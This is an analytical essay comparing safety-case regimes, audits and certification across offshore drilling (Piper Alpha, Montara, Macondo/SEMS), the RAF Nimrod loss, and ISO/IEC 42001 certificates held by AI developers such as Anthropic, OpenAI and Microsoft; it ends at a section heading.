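A modern British safety case can be 800 to 1,000 pages long. Thompson and Taylor blame a rule that it must be self-contained, so that specialists at the regulator, OMAR, can judge everything from one document. An electrical specialist wants details of the generators, while a process specialist wants the size of the relief valves. OMAR publishes about 18 assessment guides and templates for such topics. The description of the management system alone can exceed 100 pages. Companies also have to cover lavatories, windows and room temperatures, because another law on offshore installations mentions them.

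Regulators had reason to ask for detail, since a company must follow its safety case and a precise statement is easier to enforce than a general one. Wilkinson admits that HSE at first pressed for a great deal of it. The company, however, may have an incentive to be vague. Ships and Oil, a website written from practical experience of rigs, describes people compiling safety cases who find conflicting accounts of a rig's equipment and resolve them with wording too vague to help anybody. It recommends that they go aboard, read the specifications off the brass plates and trace the ventilation ducts by hand.

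On many rigs, outside consultants write the safety case. According to Ships and Oil, industry templates have become so complex that owners can hardly manage without consultants, and a crew may know that the document exists only if they have been in the manager's office. In the sample for HSE's 1995 evaluation, however, companies often gave outsiders only the risk calculations. Most of those companies operated production platforms and were going through the process for the first time, so both accounts may be accurate. A rig owner who needs a licence to drill has less reason to start from first principles, especially if a template already exists.

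The calculations can mislead people too. On one gas platform, the main export pipeline ran beside the accommodation block. A risk calculation indicated that no changes were necessary, but engineering judgement suggested otherwise. Moving the pipe would have cost too much, so the platform instead got stronger blast walls, stronger pipe supports and a system to release gas pressure automatically.

Thompson and Taylor propose keeping the full safety case for the regulator and writing a "Light" version for everyone else. The shorter version would be easier to read, but there could then be two documents to keep up to date, and only one would have legal force. Their other proposal, to move the detail into searchable databases and refer to it from the safety case, seems better. They also question their own trade, asking whether safety cases improve safety or are "simply a tool for keeping consultants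 and others busy in well-paid jobs".

### A safety case for an aircraft that everyone thought was safe

The most thorough study of a failed safety case is the Nimrod Review, published in 2009 by Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force reconnaissance plane for the government. The plane, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed and touched a very hot air pipe. The manufacturers had created this danger through design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

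Between 2001 and 2005, three organisations prepared a safety case that should have found the fire hazard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis, a Ministry of Defence project team managed and completed the work, and the research company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

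BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE's staff gave the impression that the work was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The project team did not read BAE's reports carefully. It later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated the one that destroyed the aircraft "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

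Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe saw no reason to look for hazards, so they treated the safety case as a form to complete. Transocean used much the same reasoning when it rated a blowout as unlikely.

Eight years later, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) listed twelve faults of military safety cases in general. Consultants wrote long documents to justify their invoices, and some had never seen the equipment. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, described old aircraft as if they were new, and set out to show that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process but not the content. At the Nimrod's home base, the crews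 and engineers had no part in preparing the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

Cullen had heard similar complaints in 2001, when he investigated a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A railway inspector told the inquiry that using consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective", and another witness said that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. Cullen had proposed offshore safety cases eleven years earlier as a remedy for paper systems, and he was now hearing evidence that railway companies had turned safety cases into paperwork.

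Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "Risk Cases", making them short, and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them. The new name is the least important of these changes. Requiring every case to open with its unresolved hazards would matter more, because anyone reading the Nimrod's safety case would then have seen the fire hazard on the first page.

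Hopkins argues instead that nobody independent challenged the Nimrod's safety case, because it never went to an outside regulator. This limits what the Nimrod can show about offshore safety cases, which regulators do challenge. But QinetiQ was supposed to be independent, and its staff did not open the reports. Its independence was no use without the competence and effort that Hopkins also requires.

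### Montara

The outside regulator was the weak point at Montara, an oilfield in the Timor Sea about 250 kilometres off north-western Australia. PTTEP Australasia, part of Thailand's national oil company, was developing the field with a hired rig, the West Atlas. An Australian Commission of Inquiry under David Borthwick, a former senior civil servant, reported in 2010 on a blowout at the field.

In March 2009 the crew cemented the bottom of a well called H1. Valves that should have held the cement in place failed, and fluid flowed back up the pipe. The crew pumped the fluid down again, which probably ruined the cement, and nobody tested the cement afterwards. The company then suspended the well and sent the rig away. It had planned to close the top with two pressure caps instead of another cement plug, but installed only one. When the rig came back in August, the crew removed the cap to clean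 corroded threads, did not replace it, and moved on to another well.

About 15 hours later, on 21 August, H1 blew out. All 69 people on the rig and platform escaped. Oil and gas flowed until 3 November, when the company killed the well by drilling into it from a second rig. The West Atlas had burned by then.

Eight months before the Macondo crew misread a test of their well's cement, the crew at Montara had relied on bad cement at the bottom of a well without testing it. The inquiry also found that none of the five Montara wells met PTTEP's own standards for building wells. Those standards seem to have existed only on paper, because failing to meet them was normal practice and the company's managers ashore received reports of the work.

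Australia had a specialist safety regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety Authority, which accepted or rejected the safety cases for rigs and platforms but was not responsible for the integrity of the wells beneath them. At Montara, that responsibility belonged to the Northern Territory's Department of Resources, acting on behalf of the national government. The department approved the use of the caps and, in July 2009, the drilling programme. The inquiry held that the department should have rejected the programme, and described its approach to regulation as minimalist. The department relied on what the company submitted and was unlikely to discover how the company worked.

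The Montara well was the source of the worst hazard on the rig, but nobody had to make a safety case for it. A regime that leaves such a hazard to a weaker regulator has a serious defect, however good the accepted documents are. A defender of safety cases can still argue on this basis, with some justification, that Montara does not count against them. A competent official who asked for the cement test results would have learned that there were none. The inquiry thought the rules were broadly adequate and mainly blamed the way the department had applied them.

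In 2011 the Australian government moved responsibility for wells to the safety regulator, and in 2012 it created a single authority for safety, wells and the environment. Britain still handles wells outside the safety case, but it has an independent examiner and a regulator who can stop the work. Britain's precautions did not prevent the near miss on the Sedco 711, four months after Montara.

### What a comparison between countries can show

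Accident counts cannot show whether safety cases work better than detailed rules. The United States had Macondo and Australia had Montara within eight months of each other, and one blowout each is too few to rank the two systems. A long record in one country is not much better evidence. If a country averages one such disaster every 20 years and a new law changes nothing, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the next 20 years will pass without one. A disaster-free run would have to last about 60 years before the chance of it happening by luck alone fell to 5 per cent, and the technology would have changed completely by then.

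Researchers met this problem on land in a 2006 study for HSE, which Hopkins quotes. They found no direct evidence that the safety reports required of British chemical plants had reduced the risk of major accidents, and said they would not expect any because such accidents are so rare. Hopkins and Wilkinson therefore rely largely on expert opinion. Wilkinson says that nearly all managers and most workers at hazardous sites consider safety cases very successful. But many of those managers had spent years and large budgets on them, and Whyte and colleagues' smaller group of workers was less enthusiastic.

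Comparing what the same company does under different laws is more useful. Transocean, for example, did deeper hazard studies in countries that required a safety case. Hopkins cites a former Shell auditor who said that rigs in British waters have better fire protection than those in the Gulf of Mexico because British officials can invoke the general duty. These comparisons support the regime, but they cover companies' precautions and don't directly measure how many accidents follow. They may also understate the difference, because some of the benefit may appear in countries without such a law. In the 1995 evaluation, 15 of the 16 operators said the British law had improved their operations overseas, and three large ones had adopted the approach worldwide.

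The British government has done little to improve the evidence. When the 2015 regulations came up for their first compulsory review, HSE relied on a Europe-wide report instead of doing new research, which it thought could be costly and slow.

Defenders of safety cases usually blame the failures on bad implementation. Hopkins quotes two of them, Fitzgerald and Breen, who argue that the criticisms do not affect the fundamentals. This defence can excuse any result, because an investigator will always find something that people implemented badly. Hopkins's conditions avoid this problem if someone checks them before an accident. In 2008, for example, anyone could have asked which department was responsible for the wells at Montara and whether it had the staff to challenge an operator.

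## Audited safety management in the Gulf of Mexico after 2010

After Macondo, several official inquiries urged the United States to adopt safety cases or something like them. The government chose a less demanding remedy. The Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) rule, issued in October 2010, requires every offshore operator to have a safety management system, and a 2013 revision requires operators to hire outside auditors to check it. The rule made compulsory much of what BP and Transocean already had on paper before the accident.

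### A voluntary practice becomes law

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), which then regulated offshore drilling, had considered requiring written safety management programmes in 1991. Some companies asked it to wait for a voluntary standard from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association. MMS helped write the standard, Recommended Practice 75, and asked operators to adopt it. According to the fourth volume of the Chemical Safety Board's Macondo report, published in April 2016, surveys in 1995 and 1996 found operators "well on their way", and MMS put off deciding on a compulsory rule for another ten years.

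In 2006 MMS published a study of 310 offshore incidents that killed 13 people and injured 97. Most had causes related to hazard analysis, management of change, the condition of equipment or operating procedures. MMS proposed making those parts of the programme compulsory. The Offshore Operators Committee, an industry group that included BP, discussed the proposal at a workshop in September 2009. One presentation compared the rule to a hurricane because "both are disruptive to operations and are costly to recover from". The committee argued that voluntary programmes were working and that the extra record-keeping would not make people safer.

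The Macondo blowout seven months later badly damaged the committee's claim about voluntary programmes, but the committee's complaint about record-keeping was more perceptive. The Chemical Safety Board later made a similar complaint about compulsory programmes, though it wanted a stronger rule, whereas the committee had wanted no rule.

### What operators and auditors must do

An operator must write and maintain a programme that covers hazard analysis, management of change, operating procedures, incident investigation and several other elements. Managers must review it at least once a year. The 2013 revision, known as SEMS II, added the right to stop unsafe work, plans for employee participation, and a clear rule on who has ultimate authority over the work. Unclear command had been one of the problems on the Deepwater Horizon.

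The first audit must take place within two years of the programme's start, and later ones at least every three years. Under the original rule, an operator's own staff could conduct the audits. SEMS II requires an accredited, independent firm to lead them, although the operator still chooses and pays the firm, much as Transocean paid the classification societies. The regulator must receive the auditors' report and the operator's plan for correcting the problems they found within 60 days of the audit.

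From October 2011, that regulator was the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE). An operator does not need BSEE to accept its programme before starting work. BSEE can follow up the corrective plan, carry out its own audit, fine the operator and, in an extreme case, bar it from operating offshore.

BSEE announced the results of the first cycle at a Houston conference in May 2015. The *Oil & Gas Journal* reported 100 per cent compliance in its headline. But the Chemical Safety Board cites a BSEE presentation at the same conference as evidence that many companies in the Gulf were still doing only the minimum the rules required. Both can be true, because a company can have every required element and still do little with it. The head of BSEE's SEMS section evidently saw this risk, and said operators had to show they were "not just checking off items on a list".

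### A rule without a target

The Chemical Safety Board mainly criticizes SEMS for not specifying how far an operator must reduce a risk. British and Australian law requires operators to reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). SEMS requires them to "manage" the hazards they identify, and Recommended Practice 75 asks them to reduce the likelihood or consequences of an accident "where unacceptable". The operator decides what is unacceptable. Even the federal rule for refineries and chemical plants on land has stricter wording, because it requires companies to control hazards. The board calls requirements like those in SEMS "activity-based", meaning that a company complies by completing a task, whatever the task achieves.

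The board's best example is a kick on 8 March 2010 that the Macondo crew was slow to notice. BP reviewed the incident informally, and during that review Transocean told BP that the crew needed to get better at recognising hazards. But the resulting recommendations were all technical, and neither company examined why the crew had been slow. According to the board, even this response would have satisfied SEMS, which requires an operator to have procedures for identifying causes, recommending changes and planning corrections. In this respect, SEMS required less than BP's internal rules did.

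The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Macondo Investigation Finds Risk Management and Regulatory Oversight Still Inadequate* (2016) reports that many of the risk policies BP and Transocean had before the disaster would have met the new requirements. This is a serious objection to SEMS as a remedy for Macondo, where the companies had failed to carry out their policies. Audits were supposed to prevent such failures, so their value depends largely on whether auditors can tell when nobody is using a policy.

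Without such a target, BSEE usually has to make the case for an extra precaution, whereas under ALARP a company has to justify refusing one. US law calls for the "best available and safest" technology, but BSEE's regulations generally treat compliance with them as proof that an operator is using it. To require anything more, BSEE must show that the measure is economically feasible and that its benefits outweigh its costs.

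When no regulation requires a safety measure, BSEE has to write a new rule or offer advice. In March 2000, MMS issued a safety alert urging operators to install a backup way of activating the blowout preventer on the seabed, which it called an "essential component" of a rig's emergency system. MMS could not compel operators to install a backup, because no regulation required one.

The US nuclear industry has long worked with something similar to ALARP, though American officials might object that ALARP is foreign to US law. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects plants to keep risks "as low as reasonably achievable" and lets each plant choose its methods. The board does not claim that the United States could simply copy the British system, and it admits that a law based on goals is harder to enforce than a checklist.

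### Who holds the duty

SEMS requires the operator to have a safety programme that covers its contractors' work, but it doesn't require the contractors to have their own. Contractors make up about 80 per cent of the people who drill and complete offshore wells. Of the 126 people on the Deepwater Horizon, 79 worked for Transocean and only 8 for BP, including two visiting managers. The Chemical Safety Board argues that whoever controls a danger should be legally responsible for it, which on a rig means the drilling contractor as well as the operator.

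An argument for the American arrangement is that when one company is responsible for everything, two companies cannot each claim that a job belonged to the other. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council wanted the operator to have ultimate responsibility for similar reasons. But the law can also give the contractor a separate duty, as British law does. A contractor with its own legal duty would have found it harder to say, as Transocean did after Macondo, that writing the test procedure was BP's job.

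BSEE tried to close this gap without changing SEMS. In October 2011 it cited Transocean and the cement contractor, Halliburton, for violations at Macondo, the first time the agency or its predecessors had cited contractors. Its former director, Michael Bromwich, told Congress that the offshore law allowed penalties against "any person" who broke the regulations. The drilling industry replied that the agency had "no express statutory authority" over contractors, and congressional appropriators complained that nobody had justified the new policy to them. Transocean settled in 2013 under a decree that included $400 million in fines, so its case did not test whether the citations were valid, but Halliburton appealed.

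### The regulator's power and expertise

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that BSEE was poorly equipped to judge whether an operator's controls were good enough. BSEE had no right to review an operator's analysis of major hazards before dangerous work began. It had too few staff for the amount of activity in the Gulf, and the board also found that they fell short in technical competence and credibility. The board recommended that BSEE hire more people, including specialists in process safety and in human factors, the study of how equipment and organisations affect what people do.

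An ALARP duty would achieve little without such expertise, and Hopkins makes the same argument about safety cases. If Congress had added only ALARP to SEMS, operators would probably have written another document for BSEE to file.

The board supports its case with the refinery rule, which US officials have enforced since the 1990s. It has investigated major accidents at plants covered by that rule, including the explosion at Texas City and the 2010 heat exchanger rupture that killed seven people at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington. It concluded that companies could satisfy the rule by "checking the box". These accidents show that disasters can happen under such a rule, but not that an ALARP duty would have prevented them, just as one blowout under each regime is not enough to rank the American and Australian systems.

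### What the regulator and the industry replied

BSEE's strongest reply was a well control rule it had proposed in April 2015, which called for operators to use "recognized engineering practices that reduce risks to the lowest level practicable". The Chemical Safety Board welcomed this as language close to ALARP, and the final rule, published later in the same month as the board's report, kept it. The rule answers part of the main criticism, but it covers engineering practices, and the board had pointed out that few standards exist for judging how a crew carries out an operation. BSEE had also begun a pilot programme in December 2015 to direct its inspectors towards the riskier facilities.

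The International Association of Drilling Contractors agreed with part of the board's diagnosis. In 2011 it called the rule "overly prescriptive" and asked BSEE to consider rewriting it around goals. The association had some authority on the subject, since ten countries required companies to use its guidelines for safety cases. BSEE's own advisory committee warned in 2012 that the rule encouraged operators to meet "the minimal requirements". The 2013 revision came after both comments, but it mostly added elements and still set no target.

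### Judging whether a system works

The Chemical Safety Board quotes the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council as recommending a "hybrid" system, a goal-based programme with a limited number of fixed rules. A second National Academies committee, organised by the Transportation Research Board, considered how a regulator could tell whether a SEMS programme was effective. In its 2012 report, the committee advised BSEE to use inspections, audits by operators and by BSEE, performance indicators and a whistleblower programme, rather than rely on any one method. It also concluded that a regulator cannot create a culture of safety by inspection or audit, because that culture has to come from within the company.

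Using several methods helps because they fail for different reasons. An auditor who visits every three years may see the rig on a good day, but a count of slow responses to kicks covers the whole year, and a worker who is afraid of the manager may still call a hotline. Four years later, the Chemical Safety Board found that BSEE was not using safety indicators adequately and that SEMS did too little to protect workers from retaliation. These weaknesses left BSEE more dependent on audits than the committee had intended.

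### The rule in 2025 and 2026

SEMS remains in force, but in July 2025 it still incorporated the third edition of Recommended Practice 75, from 2004, according to BSEE's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025). The industry replaced that edition with a fourth in 2019, but companies must follow the third until the regulation changes. BSEE planned a revision called SEMS III, listed in the agenda as a proposed rule, that would adopt the fourth edition, cover the cybersecurity of control systems and update the audit requirements.

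The same agenda included a plan to make every future offshore regulation expire five years after taking effect unless the Interior Department extends it. If the department adopts that plan before it issues SEMS III, SEMS III could lapse unless officials keep renewing it.

Successive administrations have changed the well control rule. In June 2019, environmental groups sued over a rollback of the 2016 version, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*. BSEE revised the rule again in 2023. In February 2026 it proposed more revisions in *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf*, following orders to expand American energy production.

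The largest change is to the regulator. After Macondo, the government split MMS so that the officials who enforced safety no longer worked for the agency that leased the seabed to oil companies. Britain had separated the two jobs after Piper Alpha. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order on 10 July 2026 that "reunifies" the two jobs in a new Marine Minerals Administration. Former investigators had warned that a merger could weaken oversight of safety and the environment. *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that leading Democrats in Congress made the same argument when they asked for an inquiry.

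The merger does not repeal SEMS, and a merged agency could still inspect well. But the Chemical Safety Board had treated an independent regulator as a condition for its other proposals, and warned that without one, oversight could become "an exercise in compliance-checking and paperwork".

### What investigators expect of an audit

SEMS relies on auditors to notice when a system has stopped working. Researchers have studied safety audits surprisingly little, given how many companies depend on them. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, analysed 44 reports on major accidents. They looked for counterfactual statements, in which an investigator describes something that could have happened but did not, such as an auditor asking to see a pump run. From these they worked out what investigators think a good audit does and how the real ones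 fell short. They found nine kinds of failure, which they sorted into four groups.

All four groups have rough parallels in the history of the Deepwater Horizon, which the table sets beside the findings of Hutchinson and colleagues.

| How the audit failed | A parallel from Transocean and its rig |
|---|---|
| Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was | DNV treated another rig's uncompleted corrective plan as an ordinary non-conformity |
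| Known problems got worse without timely action | Faults that Transocean had reported as closed were back by BP's next audit |
| People were confused about the audit's purpose and scope | DNV and the Coast Guard disagreed about what the audit of 21 April 2010 had to decide |
| Auditors missed critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork or praised a site that was in danger | DNV noted a missing statement in the manuals while maintenance was falling behind |

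Hutchinson and colleagues call one of the failures in the last group "failing silently". When auditors miss a threat and praise the site, managers end up more confident than they would have been without an audit, when they would at least have known that nobody had checked.

### The audits that leave no accident

The 44 reports cannot show how often audits fail, because investigators wrote them only after something had gone wrong. Suppose that 100 rigs each have a dangerous fault, and auditors find 90 of the faults in time for the owners to repair them. Any accidents will happen on the other ten rigs, so every accident report will describe a failed audit even though most of the audits succeeded. Investigators who know the outcome will also find it easy to name the question an auditor should have asked.

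In a survey of people who work with audits, described in Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety*, only about 30 per cent agreed that an audit followed by a major accident had been a failure. A sizeable majority thought that audits did more than help a site assess itself, because auditors probed deeply enough to uncover major hazards the site had not known about. Respondents were more divided over whether auditing had too few success stories, such as audits that had led to lower risk. Risktec is a consultancy, and the survey records opinions, but the question about success stories is a good one. If auditors regularly prevent disasters, companies should be able to point to serious faults they repaired because of an audit.

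The objection is weaker for the second group of failures, where auditors found a fault and the owner did not repair it, because the problem was visible without hindsight. BP's team reported defects on the Deepwater Horizon seven months before the explosion. The audit was good by most standards, but the two companies handled its findings badly.

Studying audits instead of accidents avoids the objection about hindsight, because the sample does not depend on whether an accident followed. *Audit masquerade*, a study by Hutchinson, took this approach and examined 327 corrective actions that companies had agreed to after audits. The connection between the audits and physical improvements in safety was weak. Discussing the results on The Safety of Work, a podcast on safety research, Hutchinson said that some audits were "very poorly calibrated" to detect daily work and its risks.

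The study is also limited because it counts corrective actions without measuring how much each one matters. One repair to a blowout preventer could improve safety more than a hundred corrected forms. Some administrative changes are also useful, such as a written procedure for the shift handover on Piper Alpha. But if auditors mostly prompt companies to change their documents, a long list of completed actions is poor evidence that a rig has become safer. Hutchinson answered "Possibly, but it depends" when asked whether audits improve the safety of work.

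Whether an audit finds problems probably depends a good deal on what the auditors examine. BP's team and ModuSpec's inspectors tested pumps, dampers and doors and found broken ones. In a management system audit, the kind SEMS requires, auditors start from a list of elements and check whether the operator has each one and follows it.

Le Coze and Dupré conclude that the logic of auditing itself does not suit complex organisations, where an accident can arise from the way elements interact even if each one passes its audit.

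Le Coze and Dupré's argument is largely theoretical, and it applies better to some kinds of failure than others. A maintenance backlog is simple, and Norwegian officials needed only four days to find that Transocean was managing maintenance badly. The argument is more convincing for the misread test at Macondo, where the mistakes of three companies combined. An auditor could have discovered that problem in advance only by following one job through all three companies while they were still planning it.

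## ISO/IEC 42001 certificates held by AI developers

AI developers also pay outside auditors to check their management systems, although no law requires it. The usual standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and IEC published in December 2023. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) hold certificates, according to CEPA, a policy think tank that calls the standard AI's "first global trust mark".

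An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that auditors found that a company's management of AI met the standard. The auditors did not have to test whether the company's models were safe. Companies mostly describe their certificates as covering products they sell, and those descriptions do not mention the training of new frontier models or their own staff's use of unreleased ones.

### What the standard requires

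A company first sets the scope of its AI management system, meaning the products and activities it will cover. Senior managers set a policy and assign duties. Staff assess what could go wrong with the company's AI systems and, separately, how the systems could affect people and society. They choose safeguards (controls) and monitor whether these work. The company must also audit itself, have senior managers review the results, and correct what falls short. Offshore operators in US waters have to do much the same under SEMS.

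An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives that cover areas such as data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers. The standard "does not mandate specific AI controls", according to Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001*. A company may leave controls out, but it must list its choices in a statement of applicability and justify each omission.

Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the Chemical Safety Board's main complaint about SEMS applies to ISO/IEC 42001 too. Two developers could find the same dangerous capability in their models, make opposite decisions about whether to release them, and both keep their certificates.

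### How a company gets a certificate

Companies get ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from certification firms they hire, not from ISO. A separate body, called an accreditor, checks each firm. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025) describes the certification process. Sigman is a manager at Schellman, which certified both Anthropic and AWS. In stage 1, auditors spend a day or two reviewing the company's policies and documents to judge whether it is ready. In stage 2, they spend one to three weeks interviewing staff, watching how the system operates and collecting evidence.

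NABCB, India's accreditor, reproduces the detailed rules in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). In stage 2, the auditors must confirm that the company "adheres to its own policies, objectives and procedures", which BP and Transocean failed to do at Macondo. The company must correct any major non-conformity before it gets the certificate, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting a minor one. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year and a full audit before renewal.

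The company normally agrees on audit dates with the certifier in advance and can object to an auditor. However, the certifier may visit unannounced, for instance to investigate a complaint. Before the audit, the company must say whether any information, such as source code or raw data, is too sensitive to show. If the certifier cannot do an adequate audit without that information, the audit cannot go ahead until the company grants access.

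Auditors see only a sample of a developer's work, so they can easily miss rare lapses. Suppose a developer should have reviewed the risks of 200 model changes in a year but skipped 10 of the reviews. An auditor who picks ten changes at random has a 59 per cent chance of missing every skipped review. If the developer skipped 100, the chance falls below one in a thousand. Sampling is therefore good at detecting that people routinely ignore a rule, provided that the auditor chooses the sample, the records are accurate and the work is within the certificate's scope.

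### The rules for certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets extra requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. Every auditor needs at least four years of work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. The audit team as a whole must understand machine learning and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the relevant part of the management system.

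Hopkins wants safety case assessors to argue as equals, but an auditor with only one year of AI experience would struggle to do that with researchers who design tests for dangerous capabilities. The lead auditor normally needs experience under someone who has conducted at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but information security audits can count instead until as late as the end of 2027.

The rules on independence are stricter. A certifier may not outsource the certification audit, carry out its clients' internal audits, or advise them on AI, information security, data protection or risk management. It still depends on its clients' fees, as the classification societies depended on Transocean's.

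Companies could buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for about nineteen months before there were rules specific to the bodies that issue them. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026) points out that accreditors had to judge certifiers in that period by older, more general requirements. Tesseract Academy sells checks of certification claims, so it has an interest in doubting the certificates, but it concedes that the early ones are not worthless. AWS, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft all announced their first certificates during those nineteen months.

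### What each certificate covers

AWS was the first major cloud provider to announce a certificate, in November 2024, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Google followed a month later. The other scopes in the table come from Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*, OpenAI's *Security & privacy* and an article in Anthropic's help centre.

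| Company | What the company lists as covered | Certifier |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe | Schellman |
| Google | Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app | Not named |
| Anthropic | No formal scope; the help article deals with commercial products such as Claude for Work and the Anthropic API | Schellman |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | Mastermind |
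| OpenAI | "consumer and business AI products and models", in its role as AI producer and AI provider | Not named |

Microsoft has since had more products certified. CentrumXP, a Polish technology site, counts eight in 2026, including GitHub Copilot and Microsoft Foundry. Bedrock gives AWS customers access to models from several developers, so its place on the AWS list is evidence about how AWS runs the service, not about how those developers trained their models.

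OpenAI's pages are inconsistent about ISO 42001. OpenAI displays a badge for the standard beside its description of the scope. But its *Product compliance status* (2026), a product-by-product chart from July, covers only security and privacy standards, and its *Trust Portal* lists four other ISO certificates without this one. The most likely explanation is that different teams maintain the pages. A customer who wanted to be sure would have to ask for the certificate.

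Checking a certificate independently is harder than it should be. Google refers customers to a public database, IAF CertSearch, but users cannot list a certifier's certificates there, Tesseract Academy found. Tesseract Academy also searched the British accreditor's public register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after a certifier announced its British accreditation for the standard. It advises buyers to ask for the certificate number, the date the certifier gained accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and the statement of applicability.

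### Training and unreleased models

OpenAI's wording comes closest to covering the training of frontier models, because it includes "models" and describes the company as a producer of AI. When it announced its certificate, Anthropic (2025) also mentioned processes for designing and developing AI systems. Neither company specifically mentions training runs or the models that its staff use before release.

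ISO/IEC 42006 gives auditors grounds to insist that a certificate's scope include training. The certifier must make sure that the scope covers "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system", which seems clearly to include the training of a model on sale. The case for including an unreleased model is weaker, because a company whose scope is a list of products could reasonably say that a model used only by its own researchers isn't one of them. The company would still have to assess risks where its certified activities connect with activities outside the scope, for example through shared computers.

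Montara shows why the scope of a management system matters, because the safety cases there did not cover the well that blew out. An AI developer could likewise have a sound management system for its products that does not cover its most capable model while that model is still in the research department. The scope statement and the statement of applicability should show whether a given company has this gap, and a short sentence on each company's website would make it unnecessary to ask.

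### What Anthropic's certificate proves

Anthropic announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, issued by Schellman, on 13 January 2025. The American accreditor ANAB had accredited Schellman for the standard less than four months earlier. If Schellman followed the usual rules, its auditors examined a sample of Anthropic's work, judged that the management system met the standard within its scope, and confirmed that Anthropic had corrected any major non-conformities. The certificate should last until about January 2028 if Anthropic passes its yearly audits.

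Certification is evidence that a company has assigned duties and carried out risk assessments, since it should not have passed without them. But the announcement names no products, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) shows no scope. A certificate also doesn't show how many minor non-conformities the auditors found or which controls the company excluded. Certifiers must keep their findings confidential unless the client agrees to release them. Microsoft offers customers its audit report as well as its certificate, which is better practice.

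ISO's rules forbid treating an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as certification of Claude itself, though a buyer could easily read it that way. Companies also may not put the certification mark on a product. Certificates can carry disclaimers, as does one that EY CertifyPoint (2026) issued to Google under a different ISO standard, for quality management, which does not express "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization".

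Schellman's certification of Anthropic does not mean that it approved the company's rules on catastrophic risk. Auditors would have checked whether staff followed the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's frontier safety framework, only if it was part of the certified system. Even then, they would not have had to decide whether the policy's thresholds were safe. Anthropic wrote that the certification "builds on" earlier work, including the policy. Elsewhere, it describes its certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks", which a reader might take to include the policy.

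AWS's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* states that a company is not certified just because it uses certified services, and Microsoft tells customers to hire their own assessor.

### Comparison with the Deepwater Horizon's certificates

The rig's certificates under the ISM Code came from a similar arrangement, but the two systems differ in some ways that matter.

| | ISM Code | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues the certificate | The flag state, or a classification society that acts for it and that the owner pays | A certification firm that the company pays |
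| Who checks the issuer | The flag state | An accreditor |
| What auditors sample | Management ashore and on each vessel; other surveyors examine the equipment | Staff, activities and records within the scope |
| What assessors must tell each other | A surveyor who finds signs of a management failure must tell the society that issued the certificate | No similar duty; the certifier generally needs the client's written consent to disclose anything |
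| What leads to withdrawal | Evidence of a major non-conformity | Persistent or serious failure, or refusal of audits, if the company does not put it right during a suspension |

The accreditor is an improvement on the Marshall Islands registry, which never sent an official aboard the rig. Sigman says accreditors watch certifiers carry out an audit and review them every year.

Reporting rules are weaker than those for drilling rigs. ABS broke a rule when it failed to tell DNV about the flooding on the Deepwater Horizon. For an AI developer, one firm may audit information security, another certify AI management and a third test models for dangerous capabilities. ISO's rules do not require these firms to exchange findings, and the confidentiality clause discourages the certifier from doing so. The developer must tell the certifier "without delay" about anything that may affect the management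 system's ability to meet the standard. The rule's examples are changes such as new owners, managers or sites. A serious incident could also qualify, but the developer first decides whether it does.

Certifiers working under ISO rules can impose milder sanctions than DNV could in April 2010, when refusing its endorsement would have affected Transocean's whole fleet. They can suspend a certificate, usually for no more than six months, or reduce its scope. A certifier is more likely to impose a sanction if a moderate one is available. But a company could drop a badly run activity from the scope and still advertise a valid certificate for the rest. A developer that lost its certificate altogether would be embarrassed and might lose customers, but no official would stop its work.

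### The case for certification

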